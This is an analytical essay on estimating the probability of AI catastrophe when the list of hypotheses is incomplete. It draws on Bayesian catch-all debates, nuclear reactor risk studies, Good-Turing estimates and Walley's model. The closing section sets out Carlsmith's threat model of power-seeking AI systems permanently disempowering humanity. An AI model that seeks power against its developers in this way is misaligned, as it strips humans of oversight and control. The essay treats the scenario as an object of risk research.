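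All of this depends on which proposals count as serious. The philosopher Paul Teller objected that Shimony had not fully explained the phrase "serious proposal", and that on any reading it is a question of fact whether serious proposals come closer to the truth than others. Shimony admitted that a precise definition would be arbitrary and that having none leaves a lot to personal judgement. He suggested that a proposal is serious if someone makes it in circumstances that have led to good hypotheses in the past. He preferred to read this widely, admitting anyone whose work meets the standards behind the right credentials, rather than only people who hold them. He also argued that refusing to favour serious proposals over frivolous ones amounts to denying that people can make intelligent guesses, which would leave little point in inquiry.

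Physicists applying this criterion can draw on a long record of successes and failures. AI catastrophe has no such record, so nobody knows which circumstances lead to good hypotheses about it. An estimator can still apply the criterion, but the list of hypotheses will partly reflect who happened to be writing about AI and what interested them.

### An unknown likelihood

Suppose an estimator has two hypotheses, H1 and H2, about how advanced AI systems acquire goals. The priors are 0.5 for H1, 0.3 for H2 and 0.2 for the remainder. An experiment then produces a result with a likelihood of 0.1 on H1 and 0.4 on H2. Its likelihood on the remainder is some unknown number x between 0 and 1. Bayes' theorem gives

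P(H2 | E) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2x) = 0.12 / (0.17 + 0.2x).

| Likelihood on the remainder (x) | H1 | H2 | Remainder | H2 ÷ H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 2.4 |

The probability of H2 can therefore be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.71. The ratio of H2 to H1 stays at 2.4 because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels:

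P(H2 | E) / P(H1 | E) = (0.3/0.5) × (0.4/0.1) = 2.4.

Salmon recommends using only this ratio. He calls the likelihood of the evidence on the catch-all totally intractable, because the catch-all includes every discovery scientists have yet to make, and estimating that likelihood would mean guessing the future history of science. Even if one undiscovered theory entailed the evidence, we could infer nothing from that about the likelihood on the catch-all as a whole. Salmon thinks scientists can do without this number because he agrees with Thomas Kuhn that they always choose between available rivals and never judge a theory in isolation.

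Even a correctly calculated ratio between two theories doesn't show whether either is any good. In the 1830s the physicist David Brewster pointed out that light passing through certain gases loses very narrow bands of colour, and that the wave theory of light could not explain why. The rival particle theory couldn't either. Salmon remarks that, in hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong at this point, because the explanation came only with twentieth-century physics.

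The extreme values of x are hard to believe. For x to be 1, every unlisted hypothesis would have to make the result certain. If the estimator assumes that the result is no more likely under the remainder than under H2, and no less likely than under H1, the range for H2 narrows to between 0.48 and 0.63. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it could be false.

More data can widen the range. Suppose a second, independent result has the same likelihoods as the first. H2 is now 9.6 times as probable as H1, but the range for H2 has widened to between 0.19 and 0.91, because two likelihoods are now unknown.

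A catastrophe estimate also depends on the unknown chance of catastrophe if the remainder is true. Suppose, after the first result, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% on H1 and 20% on H2. If the remainder has been ruled out (x = 0), the overall probability of catastrophe is about 16%. If x is 1, the overall probability can range from 7%, if catastrophe is impossible under the remainder, to 61%, if it is certain. We can therefore still compare the listed hypotheses with each other when the remainder is unknown, but we can't determine absolute probabilities, such as the probability of catastrophe.

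Sterkenburg and de Heide, following Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, describe two ways to write this down without inventing numbers. A "vocal" reasoner leaves the prior and likelihood of the remainder as symbols in every formula. A "silent" reasoner gives only probabilities conditional on the current list. Sterkenburg and de Heide object that it is unclear what the symbols mean. For example, if the remainder's prior has no definite value, it may or may not limit how much probability a new hypothesis can take from the remainder. The silent version avoids this difficulty but gives no unconditional probabilities.

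### Barnard and Lindley

Statisticians had argued about this before Shimony's essay. In a 1962 discussion reproduced in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard*, George Barnard pointed out that probabilities add up to 1 only if they cover every possibility. Since nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain the data, he preferred to use likelihoods, which do not have to add up to 1. Leonard Savage replied that one can always complete the list with "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" would be particularly vague, but thought that "something else" was usually very improbable. Barnard responded by asking how probable it is that a penny lands heads, given "something else".

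Dennis Lindley thought the problem of unlisted hypotheses was a red herring. When statisticians report a probability, he said, they mean the probability among the hypotheses suggested so far, and they will add a brilliant new hypothesis if someone thinks of one. Maurice Bartlett objected that the new hypothesis would have a prior of zero one day and a positive prior the next. Lindley answered that he held back a small probability, ε, for other hypotheses, and that his stated distribution was conditional on the truth being among the listed ones, which shared the other 1 − ε. Barnard replied that the choice of the letter ε, which usually stands for a small number, had "an emotional significance", and that the probability could be anything up to 1.

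Suppose a statistician tests a penny against one set of alternatives and concludes that the probability that it is unbiased is one third, then tests another penny against a different set and gets the same result. Barnard's main argument was that these results give no reason to act the same way in both cases. Lindley said that a third meant the same thing in both, and that he would bet at 2 to 1 on either. Barnard answered that this made sense only if Lindley knew that the condition was true. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is off if the condition turns out to be false, but Barnard said that this was not what they wanted.

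Lindley is right that a conditional probability can be correct, but people usually want more than that, as Barnard says. Two analysts may both put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, given that one of their listed hypotheses is true. If one thinks the list covers 95% of the probability and the other thinks it covers 40%, their overall views are very different. Governments and companies cannot make decisions conditional on someone's list being complete. In the same discussion, Egon Pearson suggested that people start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional and forget it when they reach the answer.

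### When a tiny remainder matters

Lindley's reserve would do little harm if a small ε always stayed small, but Fitelson and Thomason (2008) show in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* that it may not. In their example, an urn contains 10¹⁵ balls, and there are 26 theories about its contents, A to Z. Someone chose between them by flipping a fair coin until it landed heads. Heads on the first flip selected A, heads on the second selected B, and so on, so A has a prior of about 1/2 and Z a prior of about 1.5 in 100 million. Under each theory from A to Y, one ball is marked Z and all the others are marked with that theory's letter. Under theory Z, every ball is marked Z.

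To save effort, an estimator leaves out theories X, Y and Z, whose priors add up to about one in ten million. Then the first ball drawn has a Z on it. Every theory still on the list gives this draw a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, so the estimator's probability for A stays at about 1/2. With theory Z included, the probability of A falls to about 3 in 100 million. (The paper prints a figure ten times larger, but its own inputs give this one.) The omission therefore made the estimate about 15 million times too high.

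A very high prior does not prevent this. Fitelson and Thomason give a probability of 0.999999 to the theory that the Earth is roughly a sphere resting on nothing. They then imagine that every photograph from space shows a tetrahedron. If the tetrahedron theory has a prior of one in ten million, the sphere theory's probability falls to about 0.001. An estimator who had left out the tetrahedron theory as too silly would still give the sphere theory a probability of about 0.99999.

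They conclude that it is safe to ignore implausible or unknown theories if it is certain that no unknown theory makes the evidence very probable, or if at least one of the known theories in the calculation makes the evidence reasonably probable. They suspect that in many cases in the history of science, neither condition was met.

The second condition is easier to check, and we can put numbers on it. Let L be the average likelihood of the evidence on the listed hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The remainder's likelihood is at most 1, so its probability after the evidence is at most

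ε / (ε + (1 − ε)L).

With a reserve of 1% and L = 0.5, this upper limit is about 2%, so Lindley's small reserve stays small, but with L = 0.001 the limit is 91%. An estimator should therefore reconsider the remainder when AI systems do something that every hypothesis on the list made very improbable. The limit is not informative for very detailed evidence, such as the exact wording of a system's output, because such evidence is improbable on any hypothesis, listed or not.

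### Why evidence hardly lowers the remainder

We might hope that the remainder shrinks as evidence accumulates in favour of one of the listed hypotheses. Ruhmkorff (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, explains why this may not happen. Scientists often reach a theory by eliminating its rivals. Each time the evidence counts against a listed theory, the probability that this theory loses goes to the theories that are left, and the remainder gets a share of it. If the evidence eliminates every listed rival without counting against the remainder, the best theory ends up with

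P(best) / (P(best) + P(remainder)).

In the example with H1 and H2, eliminating H1 in this way raises H2 from 0.3 to 0.6 but also raises the remainder from 0.2 to 0.4. The philosopher Kyle Stanford holds that in fundamental areas of science there is probably at least one theory nobody has thought of that is as plausible as the best existing one. If so, the remainder's prior should be at least about as high as the best theory's, and the best theory's probability can never get above about 1/2. Evidence against the remainder would remove this limit, but it is hard to see how anyone could get evidence against a theory nobody has stated.

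Dividing the possibilities into a few broad cases does not solve the problem. In Ruhmkorff's example, humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, in both, or not at all, and these four cases cover every possibility. But as genetic data accumulated, researchers moved on to detailed hypotheses about how much different archaic populations had contributed, because the broad cases were too general for a fair comparison. The division into extinction and no extinction from AI by 2036 is too general in the same way, so an estimator still needs more detailed hypotheses, and a remainder for those not stated.

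Ruhmkorff does not accept that Stanford has shown that such theories probably exist, and thinks scientists may one day have evidence from the state of their science that they do not. A theory would have to remain stable for a long time while people worked hard to find alternatives, and there would have to be good reason to think they would have found any plausible ones. Research on advanced AI is too young for this, and its subject changes every few months.

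Ruhmkorff tentatively argues that, until that evidence arrives, it is reasonable to give the remainder any of a range of values, perhaps excluding 0 and 1. Part of the argument is that some scientists do better work if they believe their theories. That may be a good reason for optimism in a laboratory, but it is a weak one when other people will use the number to decide how much risk to accept.

### Two models and their reasons

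In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, Dawid and Wells (2024) give unconceived alternatives a prior. Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that each known kind of particle has a partner of another kind. In its low-energy version, colliders should be able to find these partners, but the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) has found none. Dawid and Wells calculate how confident a physicist could reasonably have been in the low-energy version before and after the LHC. They argue that they need a prior for unconceived alternatives because the overall probability of the evidence depends on it. Without it, the evidence could not significantly support the theory.

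Dawid and Wells avoid having to estimate an unknown likelihood by fixing it by definition. One piece of evidence they consider is that the strengths of three of the forces of nature nearly meet when physicists extrapolate them to very high energies. Supersymmetry combined with grand unification, the idea that the three forces have a common origin, leads us to expect this. Without either idea, Dawid and Wells put the probability of the near-meeting at about 1 in 1,000. They then add the hypothesis that some other theory, which nobody has thought of, explains it. This hypothesis has a likelihood of 1 because it is defined as explaining the near-meeting.

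For its prior they start from a judgement about physics, that about one in 40 new theories as promising as supersymmetry would turn out to be viable. They give an unconceived explanation the same 2.5%, and halve or double this for an optimist or a pessimist about physicists' ability to find the right theories. For the neutral physicist, the probability of the meeting without supersymmetry or grand unification rises from 0.001 to

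0.975 × 0.001 + 0.025 × 1 ≈ 0.026.

The evidence then favours the combined theory by a factor of about 38 instead of 1,000. Even if the coincidence were one in a billion, the factor would be only 40. Dawid and Wells conclude more generally that the strength of an argument from an extreme coincidence depends on the threat of unconceived alternatives and hardly at all on how extreme the coincidence is.

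| Physicist | Prior for an unconceived explanation | Support from the meeting of the forces | Supersymmetry before the LHC | After the LHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1.25% | 74 to 1 | 82% | 61% |
| Neutral | 2.5% | 38 to 1 | 69% | 54% |
| Pessimist | 5% | 20 to 1 | 22% | 19% |

The pessimist also starts with a lower prior for supersymmetry, 5% instead of 10%, so the last row does not show the effect of unconceived alternatives alone. The optimist and the neutral physicist both start from 10%, and their results after the LHC differ only because of their priors for unconceived explanations. Doubling that prior lowers the result modestly, by seven percentage points. But the model allows only for unconceived theories that explain a particular observation and leave the other likelihoods unchanged, while an entirely new theory could change all the likelihoods.

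Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, decided against a prior of this kind. Their model estimates whether a system is conscious according to each of 13 views about consciousness. Experts judge whether the system has features such as a model of itself, and the model averages the 13 results, weighted by how plausible other experts find each view. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that this average treats the list as complete when it is not. They considered adding an "Unknown Theory X", but did not know what prior to give it or what it would predict about any system. They also think that broad views already on the list, such as one based on similarity to living organisms, cover many undeveloped theories. In a footnote, they mention generating a random Theory X for each run of the model as a possible solution.

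Shiller and colleagues therefore do not endorse the model's absolute probabilities, and only tentatively endorse its comparisons. The evidence multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 28 for humans, 4.6 for chickens, 0.43 for 2024 large language models and 0.05 for ELIZA, a simple early chatbot. The model gives every system a prior probability of 1/6, which results in about 48% for chickens and 8% for the language models.

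Salmon showed that comparing H2 with H1 is safe because the remainder cancels in their ratio. It does not cancel when we compare chickens with language models, because an unknown theory could imply that language models are conscious and chickens are not. Suppose that Theory X implies this and has weight w in the average. Theory X reverses the ranking if w exceeds 0.40(1 − w), which happens when w is above about 29%. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, but only because the gap between the two systems is so large.

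The same test applies to comparisons between AI policies. Suppose that, on the listed hypotheses, delaying a new system lowers the probability of catastrophe from 12% to 8%. In the worst case, the remainder makes catastrophe certain with the delay and impossible without it. A remainder with a weight of 4% would then make the delay more dangerous. An estimator who thinks the worst case is too pessimistic can assume a smaller difference under the remainder, but must then say something about what the unlisted hypotheses would predict.

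## Putting a size on what was left off the list

A probability of only 4% for the possibilities left off the list can be enough to reverse the choice between two AI policies, so an estimator needs some idea of how large that probability is. The estimator can gauge it indirectly by checking how much earlier lists missed, inferring from a record of incidents how many kinds are still to come, allowing for mistakes in the argument behind a number, or reporting an interval that stays the same however finely someone divides the list.

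### The record of reactor risk studies

Core melts in nuclear reactors are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency directly, so they calculate it from a list of the ways a core could melt. According to *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014), the industry began doing this systematically with the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), produced for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A team of 60 people spent three years drawing two kinds of diagram for the study. An event tree starts from a failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of a whole system and works back to the parts and operator errors that could cause it. The team combined the probabilities along thousands of these paths and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They conceded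 that nobody could prove the list complete, but thought it unlikely that they had overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

The NRC then asked a group under Harold Lewis to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called it "conceptually impossible" to draw event trees and fault trees that are complete in the mathematical sense. In the group's view, analysts instead need to show with reasonable assurance that they left out only small contributions. The group counted an omission as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

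The reviewers disagreed about whether the study had passed this test. Nobody had found an important new accident sequence in the three years since it appeared, and some reviewers concluded that the missing sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. Others had a nagging feeling that someone would find one. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify so much confidence for a system as complex as a power plant.

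The group could not say whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, because the study had also been too cautious in places. For example, it gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident. But the group was sure that the study's stated margin of error, a factor of 5 either way, was too small. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right but that there was no way of measuring whether they were. The NRC (1979) responded in January with a policy statement withdrawing any past endorsement of the study's executive summary. Ten weeks later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

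We can compare the calculated frequencies with the actual record. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five core-damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. Raju adds three less famous partial melts, for a total of eight in 15,247 reactor-years.

| Calculated frequency per reactor-year | Observed frequency per reactor-year | Observed ÷ calculated |
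|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 1 in 3,000 (five accidents worldwide) | about 7 |
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 1 in 1,906 (eight accidents worldwide) | about 10 |
| 1 in 1.4 million (Areva's EPR design) | 1 in 1,906 (eight accidents worldwide) | about 740 |

These ratios are less precise than they look. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, warn that statistics on so few accidents are unreliable. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.75 core melts in 15,000 reactor-years. If accidents are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.1%. But one tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. Counting them as one accident leaves three accidents in total, and the chance of three or more is about 4%. The 1975 team also studied only the water-cooled reactors then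 in use in the United States, and Chernobyl's reactor had a different design.

Near misses provide more data. In response to the Lewis review, the NRC set up a programme in 1979 to study "precursors", events that would have led to severe core damage if more things had gone wrong. Analysts estimate the probability of core damage given each precursor, then add up these probabilities and divide by the reactor-years to estimate its frequency. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's estimate for US reactors from 1969 to 1979 was 2.3 in 1,000 per year, 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure for the same reactors. After Three Mile Island, operators modified their plants and the estimated frequency fell by a factor of about 100. The precursors since then support calculated values below 1 in 10,000, so the later lists seem to have done much better.

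The NRC's models still missed 30% of the significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010. This figure is more useful than any of the ratios for estimating how much a list leaves out, because it measures the share of events that were not on the list. A ratio between two frequencies also includes errors about accidents that were on the list, and many of those errors come from treating failures as independent. Raju gives the example of Fukushima's 13 backup diesel generators. If each independently had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) argues that the standard calculation cannot represent the dependence between a reactor's protections and the events that test them, and that this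 biases the result downwards.

The lists were also less accurate for the largest accidents. Sornette and colleagues compared the calculated losses with a database of 99 nuclear incidents and accidents and found that the calculations underestimated the frequency of events costing more than a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. After Chernobyl, the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70%, but the proportion that became very costly did not change detectably.

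To apply such a record to a new estimate, suppose that the true rate of catastrophe is k times the calculated rate. A calculated probability p then becomes

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With k = 6.6, the unrounded ratio for five accidents, a 1% chance of catastrophe from the listed routes becomes 6.4%. Wheatley and colleagues' 95% interval for the observed frequency is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. This puts k between 2 and 20 and the corrected probability between 2% and 18%.

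This assumes that the new list is about as incomplete as the old ones, which may not hold for AI. The 1975 team knew that a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt, and they understood the physics of melting. Analysts of AI catastrophe have not agreed on any such necessary step, so they may miss more. The error could also go the other way. Reactor vendors had a reason to prefer low figures, whereas someone who collects scenarios of AI catastrophe may give each one too much probability, or may already have added something for the unknown. No list of AI catastrophes has been checked against a record of actual ones, so the estimator has to borrow k from another field and defend the choice.

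### Kinds not yet seen

Even without an earlier list, a record of incidents contains some information about what is missing from it. If nearly every incident resembles several others, the record probably covers most of what happens. If many incidents are unlike anything else in the record, more surprises are likely. The Good-Turing estimate turns this into a number:

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n,

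where n is the number of incidents and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. With 200 incidents and 30 kinds seen once, the chance is 30/200, or 15%.

This works because the next incident should be in nearly the same position as the last of the 200 when they are shuffled into a random order. That last incident is of a kind not seen among the other 199 only if its kind occurs once in the whole record. Each of the 200 is equally likely to come last, and 30 of them are the only example of their kind, so the chance is 15%. *STADS*, a paper on software testing, reports I. J. Good's account that Alan Turing developed the estimator while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. The estimator's great advantage is that it needs no list of the kinds that might exist and no guess at how many there are.

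*STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer tests another program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Testers sort the inputs into "species", for example by which part of the program they exercise. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds a result for campaigns that have found no errors. In such a campaign, an input that exposed an error would belong to a new species, so the chance of an error on the next input is at most the chance of a new species. If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and 20 species have appeared exactly once, that upper bound is about 1 in 50,000.

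The same calculation is easy to do for AI incidents or failures in safety tests, but the result depends on what counts as a kind. Suppose one analyst sorts the 200 incidents into accidents, misuse and systems acting against their developers, and each category contains dozens of incidents. No kind has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. If another analyst records the model, the task and the exact wording of each request, every incident is unique and the estimate is 100%. Both have applied the formula correctly. A tester can use the structure of the program to define species, but there is no comparable standard for defining kinds of AI incident.

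The estimate also assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A fuzzer meets this condition fairly well if neither it nor the program under test changes, but AI developers replace their systems every few months and give them new tasks. If 24 of the 30 kinds seen once come from the 50 most recent incidents, the chance that the next incident is new is closer to 24/50, or 48%, than to 15%. An analyst can check for such a change by splitting the record by date, although the next generation of systems may produce incidents unlike even the most recent ones.

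For catastrophe, the Good-Turing estimate gives only an upper bound. If the record contains no catastrophe, the next incident can be catastrophic only if it is of a new kind, so the chance of that is at most 15%. The true chance may be far lower, since most new kinds of incident are probably minor. The bound also applies only to a single incident. A 15% chance at each of the next 200 incidents would make at least one catastrophe almost certain, so the bound rules out very little over any useful period.

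### When the argument itself is wrong

Some estimates of catastrophe rest on an argument that the event is nearly impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of catastrophe only on the condition that the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

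Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in ten thousand if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in ten million to the total risk. That is a hundred times the reported risk, so the contribution from the case where the argument is sound hardly matters. Ord and colleagues use a one in a thousand risk for the flawed case, which brings the total to just over one in a million.

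A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

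Ord and colleagues divide flaws into those of calculation, model and theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb had an adequate theory of nuclear decay, but their model left out the decay of lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a yield of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate. He calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew of radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth. Checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake, because radioactive decay was not on anyone's list of hypotheses.

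Their main case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One suggested danger was the strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. One team used this kind of argument to put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to establish.

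In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because observers can exist only where their planet has survived. They corrected for this and found an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. The original conclusion held, but the experts had relied on an argument with a gap that none of them had seen. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls pointing out other major flaws in these assessments in 2000. He says colleagues resisted even the elementary point that the size of the harm matters as well as its probability. He notes that a bound of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth still allows for about 100,000 expected deaths.

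The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create black holes. Its safety analysis gave three arguments in sequence. First, any black holes should evaporate. Second, if they did not, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. Third, if they were stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars showed that they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws were independent, all three would fail in only one in a billion cases. But a mistaken theory behind all three could make them fail at once, as the tsunami disabled the generators.

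Ord and colleagues then ask what would make the collider's risk acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths means that the chance of the safety argument being flawed and disaster occurring must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They see no good reason to assume a figure that low without further argument, since hardly anyone has a clear idea what the figure is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) likewise concludes that the upper limit on the collider's risk mostly reflects the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

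The formula also applies to arguments that a risk is high. Raju calculated that the probability of the EPR's true core-damage frequency being as low as Areva claims is at most about 1 in 100 billion, even allowing for up to a fifty-fold improvement in safety over time. The chance that his model is wrong is far larger. Wheatley and colleagues found a hundredfold improvement in the United States, which exceeds his limit of fifty. His conclusion may well still hold, since a hundredth of his observed frequency would be about seven times Areva's figure, but odds of 100 billion to 1 are not justified.

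Ord and colleagues designed the correction for much smaller probabilities than most AI estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny. If an argument puts the risk at 10% and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the corrected risk lies between 9.99% and 10.09%, whatever the risk is if the argument is flawed. But nobody should give an argument about the future of AI a 99.9% chance of being sound. With a 30% chance of a flaw, the range is 7% to 37%. The estimate then depends heavily on the risk under "not A", just as it does on the risk in the remainder, and the two are equally hard to estimate. The correction in its original form is most useful against a developer who claims that a new system has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. Accepting that figure would require strong evidence that such safety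 arguments almost never fail.

### An interval that ignores the categories

After 20 safe releases, Carnap's rule gave chances of catastrophe from 4.5% to 42%, depending on how the estimator divided the outcomes and how much weight the prior had. Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, introduced in 1996, removes the dependence on categories by giving up the single answer. In place of Carnap's equal share 1/k for each category, it uses an unknown share t, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that the next trial falls into a category that has occurred n_i times in n trials is then

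(n_i + s × t) / (n + s),

where s plays the part of Carnap's λ, the number of imaginary trials in the prior. Letting t vary gives a lower probability of n_i/(n + s) and an upper probability of (n_i + s)/(n + s). As *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) explains, the user has to choose s independently of the data, and Walley suggested 1 or 2. With no catastrophe in 20 trials and s = 2, the interval runs from 0 to 2/22, or about 9.1%. With s = 1, the upper end is 1/21, or 4.8%.

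Dividing catastrophe into accident, misuse and systems acting against their developers does not change its interval. Each of the three has an interval from 0 to 2/22, and so does catastrophe as a whole, because the three share the same two imaginary trials. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) calls this independence from the categories the embedding principle. Before any trials are observed, the interval runs from 0 to 1, which is a reasonable way to represent knowing nothing.

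The model therefore solves the problem it was designed for, but the answer is not very informative. The lower end stays at 0 until a catastrophe happens, so the model can never show that there is any risk at all. The upper end depends on s, and s = 10 would raise it from 9.1% to 33%. The interval also widens quickly when we look further ahead. With s = 2, the upper probability of at least one catastrophe in the next 20 releases is

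1 − (20 × 21) / (40 × 41) ≈ 74%.

All these figures assume that the order of the trials carries no information. That assumption fails if AI systems are safe only up to some threshold of capability. Walley's upper limit would still fall with every safe release, to about 1% after 200, until a release crossed the threshold. Anyone who takes this possibility seriously can't treat the upper limit as a safe bound on the risk.

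### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it supplies for catastrophe | Result in the worked example | What the estimator must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of earlier lists | a number | 1% becomes 6.4% | a reason to expect similar omissions |
| Good-Turing estimate | an upper bound | at most 15% per incident | a fixed way of sorting incidents, and a stable source |
| Flawed-argument formula | a number if the risk under a flaw is known, otherwise a range | one in a billion becomes one in ten million | the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one |
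| Walley's model | an interval | 0 to 9.1% per release | a value for s, and a reason to treat releases alike |

The choice depends partly on the kind of estimate that needs correcting. Walley's model suits a record of similar trials, and the flawed-argument formula suits a very low figure derived from an explicit argument. For a list of scenarios with probabilities attached, the reactor record is the closest precedent. An estimator could use its correction as a rough margin, much as engineers add a margin for unknown risks in a new spacecraft.

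The reactor comparison and the Good-Turing estimate both need someone to survive an event and record it, a weakness that matters most for the worst outcomes. Suppose every release of an AI system had a 10% chance of killing everyone. About 12% of worlds would get through 20 releases, and the people in them would all see a record with no extinctions. Because the observed frequency of extinction is zero wherever someone is alive to calculate it, dividing it by a calculated frequency cannot reveal what the list missed. Similarly, a kind of incident that kills everyone can never be counted among the kinds seen once, so the 15% covers only new kinds that leave someone to report them. Walley's interval has the same problem if the catastrophe is extinction. Survival may still be some evidence of safety, since it is more probable in a safe world, but philosophers disagree about how to count it.

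Tegmark and Bostrom could correct for this because the universe contains other evidence about planets. If cosmic accidents often destroyed planets, observers should mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Nobody has comparable evidence about other civilisations that built AI.

Near misses leave observers, so the precursor method is more promising for AI than a count of catastrophes. Suppose developers recorded ten serious near misses in five years, and each had a 1% chance of ending in extinction. The estimated risk would be 10 × 0.01 / 5, or 2% per year. The number of near misses and the period come from the record, but to estimate the 1%, someone has to describe what else would have had to go wrong.

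## Building an AI catastrophe estimate from described scenarios

An estimator can describe the steps that would lead to catastrophe, give each one a probability, and multiply. The result is too low if it leaves out paths to catastrophe that nobody has described. An estimator can also list the ways humanity might survive and multiply the probabilities that they fail, but leaving out a way of surviving makes the estimated risk too high.

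### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, works through one path to catastrophe in detail. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith divides the path into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each one a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold, so he can multiply the probabilities without assuming that the premises are independent.

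| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
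| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, but left the figures for the premises unchanged. Both totals are now dated, and the 65% in particular was a forecast from 2021. If we treat the first two premises as certain and keep his other figures, the total is 9.9%.

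Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like this. The total also leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, so an estimate of the overall risk would have to add them. But he suspects that visions of the future this specific are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed, and he has tried to allow for that in his probabilities. Anyone who corrected his figures for the unknown could therefore make the same adjustment twice.

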